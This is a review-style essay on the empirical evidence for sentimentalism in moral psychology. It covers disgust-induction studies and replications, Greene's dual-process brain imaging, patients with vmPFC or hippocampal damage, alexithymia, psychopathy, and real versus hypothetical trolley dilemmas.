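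Even this figure may be too high. The average effect was 0.17 in the published studies and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. Among the published studies, the small ones tended to report the largest effects, which would happen if small studies were published mainly when they found an effect. When Landy and Goodwin used a standard method to estimate the missing results, the effect fell to −0.01. The method assumes that missing studies caused this pattern, but the small studies might instead have used stronger smells or films. Still, the near-zero average of the unpublished studies suggests that the correction is roughly right.

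Landy and Goodwin also suspect that some of these experiments aroused other feelings besides disgust. A participant seated at a greasy desk may resent the experimenter, and her disapproval could carry over to the people in the stories.

Landy and Goodwin's analysis also bears on Prinz's claim that different kinds of offence evoke different emotions. If disgust is the response to acts that people see as unnatural, it should affect judgments of those acts most. But they found practically the same effect for offences against purity, such as sexual taboos, as for other offences.

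### The bitter drink

Tastes and smells produced larger effects than pictures. The most striking case was a 2011 experiment that Prinz published with Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik. Among the 54 people they analyzed, those who drank a bitter herbal tonic judged misdeeds much more harshly than those who drank water (d = 1.09) or fruit punch (d = 1.22).

Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment in eleven studies with 1,137 people. The participants found the tonic disgusting, rating it 5.8 out of 7 on average, but it made little difference to their moral judgments.

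| Drink | Average wrongness, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Bitter tonic | 70.7 |
| Water | 68.9 |
| Fruit punch | 71.3 |

In one analysis by Ghelfi and colleagues, people who drank the tonic judged slightly but significantly more harshly than people who drank water. Fruit punch had much the same effect, although few people find it disgusting. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might explain the difference.

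Johnson, Donnellan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, likewise found no effect of disgust in two samples totalling 1,412 people, and sensitivity to bodily states made no difference. Smaller studies still report effects, but the effects are inconsistent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, found that 36 students judged cruelty more harshly when smelling fish than when smelling strawberries, but their judgments of impure acts did not change. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity* (2014), 51 people became more willing to accept sacrificing one person for several after subliminal exposure to disgust (d = 0.53), the opposite of what the experimenters had expected.

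### Why neither result would settle the dispute

Even if foul smells and tastes never change anyone's moral verdicts, a sentimentalist can still say that horror makes the push seem wrong. The reader who smells fish feels disgust at the fish and horror at the push, and nothing in the theory requires the disgust to add to the horror. Keeping them apart may even be a sign of good judgment. Disgust may also be the wrong emotion to study, since most sentimentalists would expect people to feel anger at a bribe. Landy and Goodwin accept that the participants' own anger at the misdeeds, which nobody manipulated, could have produced most of their condemnation.

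A null result still weakens the case for sentimentalism. Landy and Goodwin think these experiments were arguably the best evidence that emotion drives moral judgment, and May agrees. The result also counts against the view that people reach moral verdicts by noticing how their bodies feel. If disgust at a drink and disgust at an act feel alike, people who judged this way should often confuse them, and the large studies suggest that they rarely do.

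Even if disgust reliably made people harsher, that wouldn't show that moral judgments consist of feelings or that people make them without reasoning. A headache may make a teacher mark essays more severely, but the teacher still reasons about them. A rationalist can accept that disgust biases moral reasoning, by drawing attention to the worst features of an act or by serving as evidence from which people infer that it is wrong. Most of the experiments also used acts that people already condemn, so a positive result would show that disgust makes wrongs seem worse, not that it makes acts seem wrong in the first place. Landy and Goodwin found only 13 studies of innocent acts like Dan's. The average effect was 0.21, but the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

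### Measuring the reaction to the case itself

Other researchers measure people's emotional reactions to a case without trying to change them. In a 2011 study that Landy and Goodwin describe, Edward Royzman, Goodwin and Robert Leeman gave people dilemmas in which someone could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. People's beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their verdicts better than whether they felt more disgust at the incest or more sympathy for the potential victims. This counts against Prinz's view that the stronger emotion determines the verdict, though people may be poor at rating the strength of their own feelings.

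Bodily measures fit sentimentalism better. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler (2012), in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, report that healthy people who sweat more, as measured by skin conductance, in response to dilemmas about harming one person for the good of several are less willing to endorse the harm. They combine this with evidence from patients with brain damage to conclude that emotions cause at least some moral judgments. Taken alone, the finding about healthy people could also mean that they sweat because they have recognised the act as wrong.

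### Greene's brain scans and the dual-process theory

In 2001 Joshua Greene and his colleagues looked for integral emotion by scanning people's brains as they considered "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge case and "impersonal" ones like the switch case. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas the researchers associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, and less in areas associated with working memory. People were also slow to approve of the harmful act in personal dilemmas, as if they had to overcome resistance.

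In 2004 the researchers compared different answers to the same kind of dilemma. In one example, villagers are hiding and a crying baby will give them away unless someone kills it. When people approved of such acts, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active, an area that Greene's group linked to abstract reasoning and self-control. The theory they developed from these results explains a response to the footbridge case like this:

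1. The thought of pushing the man quickly arouses a negative emotion, which favours refusing.
2. Slower reasoning compares one death with five, which favours pushing.
3. The anterior cingulate cortex registers the conflict.
4. If reasoning and self-control overcome the emotion, the person approves of the push, but only after a delay. Otherwise she refuses.

The switch case arouses little emotion, so reasoning usually prevails. On this theory, emotion explains why some people refuse the push but not why others approve of it. The theory is therefore a partial version of sentimentalism's causal claim, and it leaves open whether emotion makes the push seem wrong or only stops people from accepting it.

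### Quinlan and Cohen's critique

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that neither the scans nor the later experiments support this theory. One objection concerns the labels. Researchers usually count approval of the push as "utilitarian" and refusal as "deontological", meaning based on duties or prohibitions, and then treat the answer as a sign of how the person reached it. Quinlan and Cohen say that this requires three assumptions:

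- People use only these two kinds of thinking, and never guess or ask what a good person would do.
- Reasoning about consequences always favours the larger group, and the other kind of thinking always forbids the killing.
- Neither kind of thinking goes wrong.

None of these is safe. A reader might refuse the push because she calculates that a society in which people push strangers off bridges would be terrifying. Another might approve because she pities the five. Researchers using these labels would count the first response as emotional and the second as rational. Quinlan and Cohen add that if half of a sample approves, everyone in it may have been guessing. An experiment that relies on these labels cannot also test whether they are correct.

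Their other main objection is to reverse inference, which means concluding from activity in a brain area that a particular mental process was going on. The strength of the inference depends on how selective the area is:

P(emotion | activity) = P(activity | emotion) × P(emotion) / P(activity)

In a hypothetical example, half of all tasks involve emotion, and a brain area becomes active in 80% of those. If the area is active in only 10% of the other tasks, seeing it active raises the probability that a task involves emotion from 50% to 89%. If it is active in 60% of the other tasks, the probability rises only to 57%.

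Greene's "emotional" areas look more like the second case. Quinlan and Cohen note that these areas overlap with the default mode network, which is active when people rest or let their minds wander. In one study of working memory, the network's activity depended on how much detail people were keeping in mind rather than how emotional the material was. Perhaps readers imagine the footbridge in more detail than the switch. The 2001 scans also compared types of dilemma rather than types of answer, so they could not show that people who refused felt more emotion than people who approved. In 2004, one area that Greene's group linked to emotion was more active when people approved. The group said this did not undermine their theory, but did challenge the "overly simple view" that divides the two kinds of verdict between cognition and emotion.

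The evidence from response times has also weakened. When other researchers removed a few dilemmas in which almost everyone refused, the response times for approvals in personal dilemmas no longer fitted the theory. Greene largely accepted this and shifted the emphasis from kinds of dilemma to kinds of verdict. In a new experiment, his group had people watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they judged difficult dilemmas. The extra task slowed only approvals, as the theory predicted, but did not make them rarer. In a later study of over 1,400 people, neither mental load nor time pressure changed how often they approved. In another study, people gave an instant answer and then a considered one, and about 87% of those who finally approved had approved from the start.

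Quinlan and Cohen go too far in concluding that the theory is unfalsifiable, because some of the findings they cite contradicted its predictions. Their third assumption is also stronger than the theory needs. Answers could be a useful sign of people's thinking even if people make mistakes, just as a medical test can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. But doctors can check a test against independent evidence of the disease. Without an independent way to identify emotional and unemotional thinking, nobody knows how often the labels are wrong.

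May mentions work by Guy Kahane and colleagues suggesting that the activity in the scans reflects whether a verdict is intuitive or counterintuitive, rather than whether it is emotional. Refusing to push the man is usually intuitive, so the footbridge case alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### From cause to constitution

The findings on disgust give little reason to think that incidental feelings affect moral verdicts much. The brain scans and bodily measures record reactions to the case itself, as sentimentalists require, but they show only correlations. To show that horror causes the verdict, an experimenter would have to change the horror without changing anything else about the case. Changing the story does not do this. If the bystander opens a trapdoor instead of pushing the man, people may be less horrified, but they are also judging a different act.

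A drug that reduced bodily arousal would be a better test than a smell because it would leave the story unchanged. But it might still alter attention or reasoning, and it might slow someone's heart without making her less horrified. Researchers would need to show that the drug had reduced her horror.

Even then, a change in verdict would show only that the feeling is a cause of the verdict. Reduced horror might change a reader's verdict because the push no longer seemed wrong to her, or because it still seemed wrong but she found that impression easier to overrule. The sentimentalist account of intuitions predicts the first, while a rationalist could accept the second. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask her both whether the bystander should push and whether pushing still seems wrong to her when she sets her considered opinion aside.

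## Brain damage, alexithymia and psychopathy: judging with reduced emotion

Some people lose much of their capacity for emotion through brain damage, and others seem to have had little of it since childhood. If horror is what makes the push in the footbridge case seem wrong, the push should not seem wrong to someone who cannot feel horror. Researchers have mostly studied whether such people still judge acts to be wrong, which is a different question from whether the acts seem wrong to them.

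### What a loss of emotion could show

People might need emotion every time they make a moral judgment. Or they might need it only to learn morality, and could keep applying what they had learned after losing their emotions, as someone who goes deaf can still write the language she learned by ear. A more modest possibility is that emotion only influences moral judgments, so that people without it would still make them but would decide some cases differently.

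| Role of emotion | Someone who loses it as an adult | Someone who lacks it from early childhood |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for every moral judgment | Stops making moral judgments | Never makes them |
| Needed only to learn morality | Judges normally | Never learns to judge, or judges very abnormally |
| One influence on verdicts | Judges, but decides some cases differently | Judges, but decides some cases differently |

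Real patients never fit the table exactly. They lose some emotions and keep others, and the same injury may affect their imagination or their understanding of other people.

These predictions are also about judgments, which Kauppinen thinks people can make without emotion. On the bold version of his view, someone who no longer feels horror at the push can still believe that it is wrong. But if she approves of it, it should not still seem wrong to her, as it does to the utilitarian.

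### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, is a region at the lower middle of the frontal lobes. People who suffer damage to it as adults usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of moral rules but feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six such patients. All six had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures. A neuropsychologist who did not know the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

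The patients read 50 short stories, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Eighteen stories had no moral content, 11 were "impersonal" like the switch case, and 21 were "personal" like the footbridge case. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal stories by how much the comparison groups agreed about them. Almost everyone in those groups refused to do the harmful act in the eight "low-conflict" stories, but they disagreed about the 13 "high-conflict" ones.

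| Kind of story | Example | vmPFC patients' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal | Turning a runaway trolley towards one person | No significant difference from the other groups |
| Personal, low conflict | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | All six refused in every story |
| Personal, high conflict | Smothering a baby to save a number of people | Odds of approving 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of other brain-damaged people |

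If the odds of approving were 4.7 times as high, a 34% chance of approving would become about 71%. In every high-conflict story, the vmPFC patients approved at a higher rate than either comparison group.

The low-conflict results are evidence against the view that every moral judgment requires an emotion. Healthy raters found the acts in those stories just as emotional as the acts in the high-conflict ones, yet the patients rejected every low-conflict act. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as a rule against harming people and a rule in favour of the greater good. Neither rule permits abandoning the baby, but the rules conflict over smothering the baby, and healthy people's emotions help settle that conflict.

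A defender of Prinz can reply that the patients' emotions were weak rather than absent, and that a little guilt may be enough to make them reject an act when there is little reason to do it. Each story also ended with a question of the form "Would you ...?", so the patients reported what they would do. Someone might agree to smother the baby while thinking it wrong, or refuse to abandon a baby because she would never want to, whether or not she thought it wrong.

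In *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007) asked seven patients and 12 healthy people whether certain acts were acceptable. The patients were more willing to call personal violations acceptable, and did so more quickly, but they judged impersonal cases much as the healthy people did. So damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex appears to change some moral judgments as well as what people say they would do.

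### Approving without a bodily reaction

In *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) measured skin conductance while people considered moral dilemmas. Healthy people typically sweated more before approving of a personal harm such as the push, and those who reacted most strongly approved least often. The vmPFC patients approved more often than the controls, and did so without sweating more beforehand.

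The healthy people who approved resemble the utilitarian at the footbridge. The patients seem to have had nothing to overcome, which would also explain why Ciaramelli's patients answered quickly. A sentimentalist can say that the harmful acts no longer seemed wrong to them, but neither study included a question about how the acts seemed. A rationalist can reply that the damage weakened the patients' intellectual impression of wrongness, and that this is why they stayed calm.

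The Knobe effect is people's tendency to see harmful side effects as more intentional than helpful ones. If a chief executive starts a programme to increase profits and it also harms the environment, most people say the executive harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, they are less inclined to say the executive helped it intentionally. Starita, Degni and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect*, asked 11 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and 23 healthy people to rate how intentional side effects were on a scale from 0 to 10. The healthy people rated harmful side effects at 8.7 and helpful ones at 6.2. The patients' ratings, 7.0 for harmful side effects and 6.3 for helpful ones, did not differ reliably.

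Everyone also rated how morally acceptable each side effect was. The severe harms and great benefits affected people's lives or health, while the mild ones affected things like a friend's reputation.

| Side effect | Healthy people | vmPFC patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Mild harm | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Mild benefit | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Great benefit | 8.9 | 7.5 |

The patients still rated harms as far less acceptable than benefits, so they were still making moral judgments. But they rated severe harms almost as leniently as mild ones. When they rated how negative each story was, they rated the severe harms as worse, just as the healthy people did. The damage therefore seems to have reduced the moral weight they gave to a harm without stopping them from seeing how bad it was.

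It is less clear that reduced emotion was responsible. As a sentimentalist would expect, the healthy people reported more arousal at the severe and great effects than at the mild ones, while the patients reported little difference. The skin responses fit the sentimentalist account less well. The patients had fewer of them overall, but the difference from healthy people was statistically reliable only for the mild stories, whereas the groups' judgments of harm differed most when the harm was severe. Starita and colleagues also found that people who reported more arousal at severe harms judged them less acceptable (r = −0.45), but they combined patients and healthy people in this calculation, so a difference between the groups on both measures could have produced much of the correlation.

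### What else the damage changes

Patients with vmPFC damage also have trouble with other people's intentions. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they tend to judge acts by their outcomes, so they give unusual verdicts on accidents and failed attempts to harm someone. May can use this to explain why they approve of the push. A patient who gave little weight to the bystander's intention to use the man as a means would mainly compare one death with five, and her verdict would change because her reasoning had changed.

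These patients do not lack anger, which is a problem for the answer a sentimentalist could give, that intentions matter to most of us because bad ones make us angry. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to share a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do, although they would gain by accepting. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that reduced emotion is too simple to explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens concern for others but also makes people worse at controlling frustration, and that an unfair offer frustrates the player personally. This is plausible, but it means that the patients' verdicts on the stories are evidence about concern for others, not about emotion in general.

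Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, try to explain both results by proposing that the region has two functions. It first compares an option with a moral principle, such as one against killing innocent people, and helps to produce an aversion to the option. It then reassesses that emotion in light of the person's situation and goals. Damage would leave patients with too little aversion to the push and too little control over their annoyance at a bad offer. If this is right, the patients lack an emotion that influences most people's verdicts. But the comparison with a principle comes before the emotion, which is closer to Reid's order than to Hume's.

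Quinlan and Cohen report a further difficulty for Greene's dual-process theory. The damage included an area that Greene had linked to the self-control people need to approve of such harms, so under his theory, losing it should have made approval rarer.

### Damage in childhood, and dementia

People who suffer vmPFC damage in childhood make more abnormal moral judgments than patients injured as adults. According to a University of Iowa (2014) announcement of a study, they approved of significantly more self-serving acts that broke moral rules or harmed others. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or harm an annoying boss.

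We would expect this difference if people need emotions to learn morality but can later apply it without them. That fits what Prinz and Nichols think about how children acquire morality. But early damage might also make a child worse at foreseeing consequences or learning from punishment. And even if children learn morality through emotion, what they learn may be a belief.

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which blunts emotional reactions in people who learned morality normally, complicates the contrast between children and adults. In *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017) gave the same 50 stories to 13 patients and 19 healthy people. The patients approved of more low-conflict acts than the healthy people did, whereas Koenigs's patients had always refused such acts. In one of these stories, a driver has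 to decide whether to leave an injured hiker by the road to protect the car's leather seats, though the hiker will probably lose his leg without help. A utilitarian would certainly stop for the hiker, yet researchers count approval of leaving him as a "utilitarian" answer.

Van den Stock and colleagues found that the patients' answers to these stories correlated with how well they recognised emotions in faces, even after allowing for general mental decline and difficulty with grammar. Adults may therefore also need some emotion to keep making ordinary moral judgments, and Koenigs's patients may have kept enough of it. But the dementia patients had poorer memory, language comprehension and abstract reasoning than the healthy people, so their answers are weak evidence about what emotion alone contributes.

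### Stronger arousal and more refusals

The brain uses the hippocampus to remember events and imagine scenes. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, gave Koenigs's stories to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. The patients approved of 34% of the high-conflict acts, and the healthy men 65%. The two groups gave similar answers on the other stories.

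The patients also sweated more than the healthy men, and most said they had refused because of an instinctive aversion to harming anyone. The healthy men described an emotional reaction too, but said they had then considered the lives they could save. People with stronger reactions refused more often, while vmPFC patients, who had weaker reactions, refused less often. These results seem to fit the theory that emotion leads people to refuse.

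These results fit the sentimentalist account less well than they seem to. The hippocampal patients sweated more during every kind of story, even one about harvesting turnips, which had no moral content, so greater arousal alone does not explain why their judgements differed from the healthy men's only on the high-conflict stories. The patients also said that they had not pictured those stories in any special detail, whereas the healthy men had imagined them vividly. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not properly imagine the consequences of acting, so nothing opposed their aversion to killing. If so, their refusals are evidence about the role of imagination as much as emotion.

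McCormick and colleagues also report that Koenigs's vmPFC patients approved of 70.5% of the high-conflict acts on average, close to the 65% among the healthy men in their own study. Approval rates among healthy people evidently vary a great deal between groups, so nobody could tell from a person's answers alone whether her emotions were damaged.

### People who cannot identify their emotions

People with alexithymia find it hard to identify and describe their own emotions. When they are upset, they may not know whether they are sad, frightened or angry. This is different from having no emotions, because someone can be furious without realising she is angry. Díaz and Prinz (2023), in *The role of emotional awareness in evaluative judgment*, note that findings conflict on whether people with high alexithymia have impaired emotional experience.

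Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, gave 331 Italian speakers an alexithymia questionnaire and two dilemmas. One was the footbridge case. In the other, hitting a switch diverts toxic fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. People with higher alexithymia tended to find the push more morally appropriate. They also reported less empathic concern (warmth and compassion for others), and their lower concern statistically accounted for the link between alexithymia and approval. These people may have approved of the push because they cared less about the man, not because they could not name what they felt.

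People without a clinical condition show a similar pattern. Gleichgerrcht and Young (2013), in *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, asked 1,339 people about the trolley cases. The 16% who approved of the push scored 20.5 out of 28 for empathic concern, compared with 24.4 for everyone else (d = 0.51). The two groups scored about the same on a questionnaire about which everyday acts are wrong. They also reported similar personal distress (discomfort at other people's suffering), which suggests that a general dislike of upsetting scenes doesn't explain why most people rejected the push.

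These studies link verdicts to concern for others, but they measured both at about the same time and changed neither. Concern, which is not the same as horror, might change verdicts by making people horrified or by helping them notice reasons against killing the man, and the questionnaires do not distinguish between these explanations.

Díaz and Prinz tested a more specific prediction. If different emotions underlie different evaluations, as fear may underlie judgments of danger, people who confuse their emotions should also confuse the evaluations. In the first study, with 148 people, the participants looked at 12 pictures, including a snake, a violent scene, a dirty fridge and a car accident. Half rated how afraid, angry, grossed out and sad each picture made them. The other half rated how far it showed something dangerous, offensive, foul or an irrevocable loss, from 0 to 100. For each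 picture, Díaz and Prinz calculated how well a person separated the four:

differentiation = (highest rating − average of the other three) / average of all four

Someone who rates a snake 80 for danger and 20 for everything else scores (80 − 20)/35 = 1.7, while someone who rates it 80 for danger and 60 for everything else scores only (80 − 60)/65 = 0.3. People with high alexithymia separated both the emotions (d = 1.05) and the evaluations (d = 0.97) less well than people with low alexithymia, though only 15 people in the comparison of evaluations had high alexithymia. A second study, with 296 people, found a much smaller difference in evaluations (d = 0.34). Difficulty in identifying feelings still predicted poorer separation after Díaz and Prinz controlled for attention and reasoning skill. People who reasoned better also separated the evaluations better, whatever their level of alexithymia.

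Díaz and Prinz take these results to support sentimentalism. But some people may give similar ratings to every question about a picture, and the studies did not check whether people with alexithymia also do this for questions that have nothing to do with value. Judging something offensive is also different from judging it wrong.

The results may even be a problem for Kauppinen's account. If fear itself presents the snake as dangerous, the snake should seem dangerous to anyone who fears it, including someone who cannot name her fear. Difficulty naming emotions should matter more if people first recognise what they feel and then infer from it what the thing is like. In that case the emotion would be evidence for the evaluation, and the person would not have an intuition in Kauppinen's sense. He could reply that alexithymia makes the emotions themselves less distinct, but researchers disagree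 about whether it does.

### Psychopathy

Psychopaths feel little guilt or empathy and often harm others, and many show these traits from an early age. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave psychopaths a task that tests the distinction Nichols draws between moral rules and conventions. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018) reports Blair's finding that they did not distinguish, for example, hitting someone from spitting. Haidt, Nichols and Prinz took this as evidence that psychopaths' emotional problems had stopped them from understanding morality.

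However, Blair's psychopaths unexpectedly treated breaches of convention as if they were moral offences too. People in custody may want to show that they have learned the rules, and condemning everything is a safe way to do that. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced this incentive with a forced-choice version of the task. They told offenders how many of the listed acts members of society had rated as morally wrong, and asked them to pick out those acts. Psychopaths did no worse than other people on this version.

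In a 2018 meta-analysis, Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to people's answers on moral tasks. Starita and colleagues mention a study in which adolescents with psychopathic traits showed the normal Knobe effect. But Patil and Silani list several studies in which psychopaths, or people with psychopathic tendencies, were more willing to approve of acts like the push. Overall, the evidence suggests that psychopathy changes some moral judgments, but that people with it can still tell which acts others consider wrong.

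This removes what had looked like some of the best evidence that moral judgment requires emotion, but it does not refute the claim. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* points out that psychopaths may have kept whatever emotions moral judgment requires.

### "Wrong" in inverted commas

Sentimentalists can also deny that psychopaths make real moral judgments. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. Someone who calls stealing "wrong" in this sense means only that other people call it wrong. An atheist can likewise identify what a religion counts as sins without believing in sin.

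Results from Aharoni's task can't answer this objection, because participants only had to identify what other people rated as wrong. Someone who used moral words only in inverted commas, to report what others call wrong, could get every answer right.

The main argument for the objection is that psychopaths say that harming people is wrong but seem unmoved by this. According to motivational internalism, a person who sincerely thinks she ought to do something is motivated to do it, at least a little. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* tries to derive a role for emotion from this thesis. It argues that a disposition to act must have some underlying basis, just as a glass is fragile because of its microscopic structure, and that emotion is the best candidate. If so, anyone without the relevant emotions would lack the disposition and would not be making a moral judgment. But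 the argument depends on internalism, and many philosophers think that a person can know she ought to help and not care.

The philosopher Adina Roskies has argued that patients who suffered vmPFC damage as adults are harder for internalists to dismiss than psychopaths. These patients learned moral words while their emotions were normal, and it would be strange if the injury changed what they mean by "wrong". An internalist can answer that they are still slightly motivated, or that they only repeat what they used to believe. Neither answer is absurd, but an internalist who can always give one of them is no longer relying on evidence about patients.

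If the inverted-commas objection treats lack of motivation as proof of insincerity, it is true by definition of anyone who is unmoved, and no experiment could count against it. But it can be tested if it is a claim about how people use the word "wrong". Someone who means only "what people call wrong" should withdraw his verdict when he learns that most people disagree with it. He should also find it confused to say that everyone approves of an act that is nevertheless wrong. Researchers could present psychopaths with unfamiliar cases, tell them falsely what the majority thinks, and see whether they defer more than other people do. They would have to ensure that participants had nothing to gain by agreeing or by appearing principled.

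If psychopaths passed such a test, that would be good evidence that they make moral judgments of their own. It would count against Prinz's theory to the extent that they lack the emotional dispositions the theory requires. Kauppinen could accept the result, because he expects psychopaths to lack only the intuitions.

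## Judging a described case and facing a real one

Patients, psychopaths and healthy volunteers have mostly judged moral cases described in a few lines of text about strangers, knowing that their answers would hurt nobody. If moral intuitions are emotions, these judgments may be a poor guide to them, because a reader may feel little while someone actually standing on the footbridge might be horrified. If intuitions are intellectual seemings, the reader and the person on the bridge should have much the same intuition, provided they understand the same facts.

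### Real stakes and emotional engagement

Standing on the bridge differs from reading about it in at least two ways. The stakes are real, because someone will die. The person on the bridge is also likely to be emotionally engaged, since she can see the man and hear the trolley. Real stakes and emotional engagement can each occur without the other. A film can make viewers cry over fictional people, and an official can stop a stranger's benefits with a few keystrokes and feel nothing.

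| | Little engagement | Strong engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined stakes | Reading the footbridge case | Watching a film about slavery |
| Real stakes | Cancelling a stranger's payment online | Giving a painful shock to someone in the same room |

*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* distinguishes experimental realism, which is whether participants find a study engaging and take it seriously, from mundane realism, which is whether the study resembles everyday life. A real runaway trolley would engage anyone, but it would not resemble everyday life, because few people ever encounter one. Written dilemmas also vary in how engaging they are. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) wrote dilemmas based on historical events and tested them on 789 people, who found them more realistic, less absurd and more engaging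 than the usual dilemmas.

### Choices that affect someone

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave people £20 and 20 chances to spend some of it protecting another volunteer from electric shocks. Spending £1 stopped a shock, and spending nothing delivered the strongest one. At the end, participants could press a button that multiplied whatever they had left by up to ten, so they could take home up to £200. They had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and after each choice they watched the volunteer's hand react on a screen. In fact, the volunteer was working with the experimenters, and the videos had been recorded beforehand.

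Twenty people made these choices. Another 26 read a short description and said what they would do.

| | Real choice | Written description |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount kept | £12.52 | £1.53 |
| Share who kept anything | 100% | 7% |

FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 other people for a prediction, and 74% thought that participants would be kinder when the shocks were real. Part of the difference between those who read about the choice and those who faced it may come from the format. The readers answered one question about the whole £20, while those facing real shocks made 20 separate decisions and could hold back a few pence each time. That might explain why everyone in the second group kept something, but probably not why they kept more than half.

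Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice to create a real version of the switch case. They recruited 208 students, 192 of whom went through with the choice. Each student saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, a painful but non-lethal shock would go to the five mice unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. Another 83 students only read about this situation. 16% of the students who faced the mice did not press the button, compared with 34% of those who only read about them.

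No mouse received a shock. Afterwards the students said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. But most had still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results.

In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm when they thought it was real. Colman, Gold and Pulford found the opposite in an experiment they describe in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal. Among British participants, 91% of those who imagined the case said they would click, but 80% did so when the meals were real. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%.

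Bostyn and Roets (2019) point out that the experiment itself had provided these meals, so the children gained overall whatever the participants did. The children were also on another continent, and the effects were weeks away. The stakes were real, but little about the situation engaged anyone's feelings. This may be why the results differ, though the harms, the victims and the participants differed too. Whatever the reason, real stakes do not always change people's choices in the same direction.

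### Engagement without real stakes

FeldmanHall and colleagues also ran a version in which 15 people met the other volunteer, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, but only imagined the money and the shocks. They kept about as much money as the people who thought both were real (p = .91). Two less vivid versions, a longer text and a computer task without the meeting, gave results in between. People's engagement with the situation therefore seems to explain most of the gap between the written description and the real choice, although groups of 15 and 20 are too small to rule out a moderate effect of real stakes.

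The vivid versions made people more selfish. They may have made the victim's pain harder to ignore, but they also made the money more tempting, and wanting £200 is also a feeling, which competes with pity.

Francis, Howard and colleagues put the footbridge case into virtual reality in *Virtual Morality* (2016). Each participant wore a headset and saw a large man standing in front of her on the bridge and a trolley heading for five people on the track, who began to shout for help. A voice told her she could save the five by pushing the man, and she had ten seconds to do it with a joystick. Other participants read the case and said whether pushing the man was morally acceptable and whether they would do it.

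| | Pushed the virtual man | Readers who called the push acceptable | Readers who said they would push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 40 people | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second study, 60 people | 63% | 10% | 10% |

Everyone in a headset knew that nobody would really die, so real stakes cannot explain the difference. The difference is also a problem for Greene's theory, according to which a stronger emotional reaction to the push should lead more people to refuse. Participants' heart rates rose by about five beats a minute in the virtual footbridge case and fell during a virtual task with no moral content, yet those with larger increases were no less likely to push. This last finding is weak evidence because the measurement continued until after the crash, so some of the increase was probably a reaction to seeing virtual people die.

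Francis and colleagues suggest that when people could see the five, the thought of letting them die outweighed their aversion to pushing. If so, engagement increased concern for the five as well as any horror at the push. But perhaps moving a joystick because a voice suggested it did not feel much like killing anyone. Participants who played more video games were no more likely to push, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

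### How well written answers predict choices

The students in Bostyn's study had rated ten written dilemmas a week or two before they faced the mice. Those who thought it more appropriate to sacrifice one for several were not significantly more likely to press the button. In the group that only read about the mice, the ratings did predict whether students said they would press it. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that written dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

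Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and found no significant difference between the two groups in how well the ratings predicted choices. A link can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if it is equally strong in both. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point and replied that their study had been too small to detect such a difference reliably.

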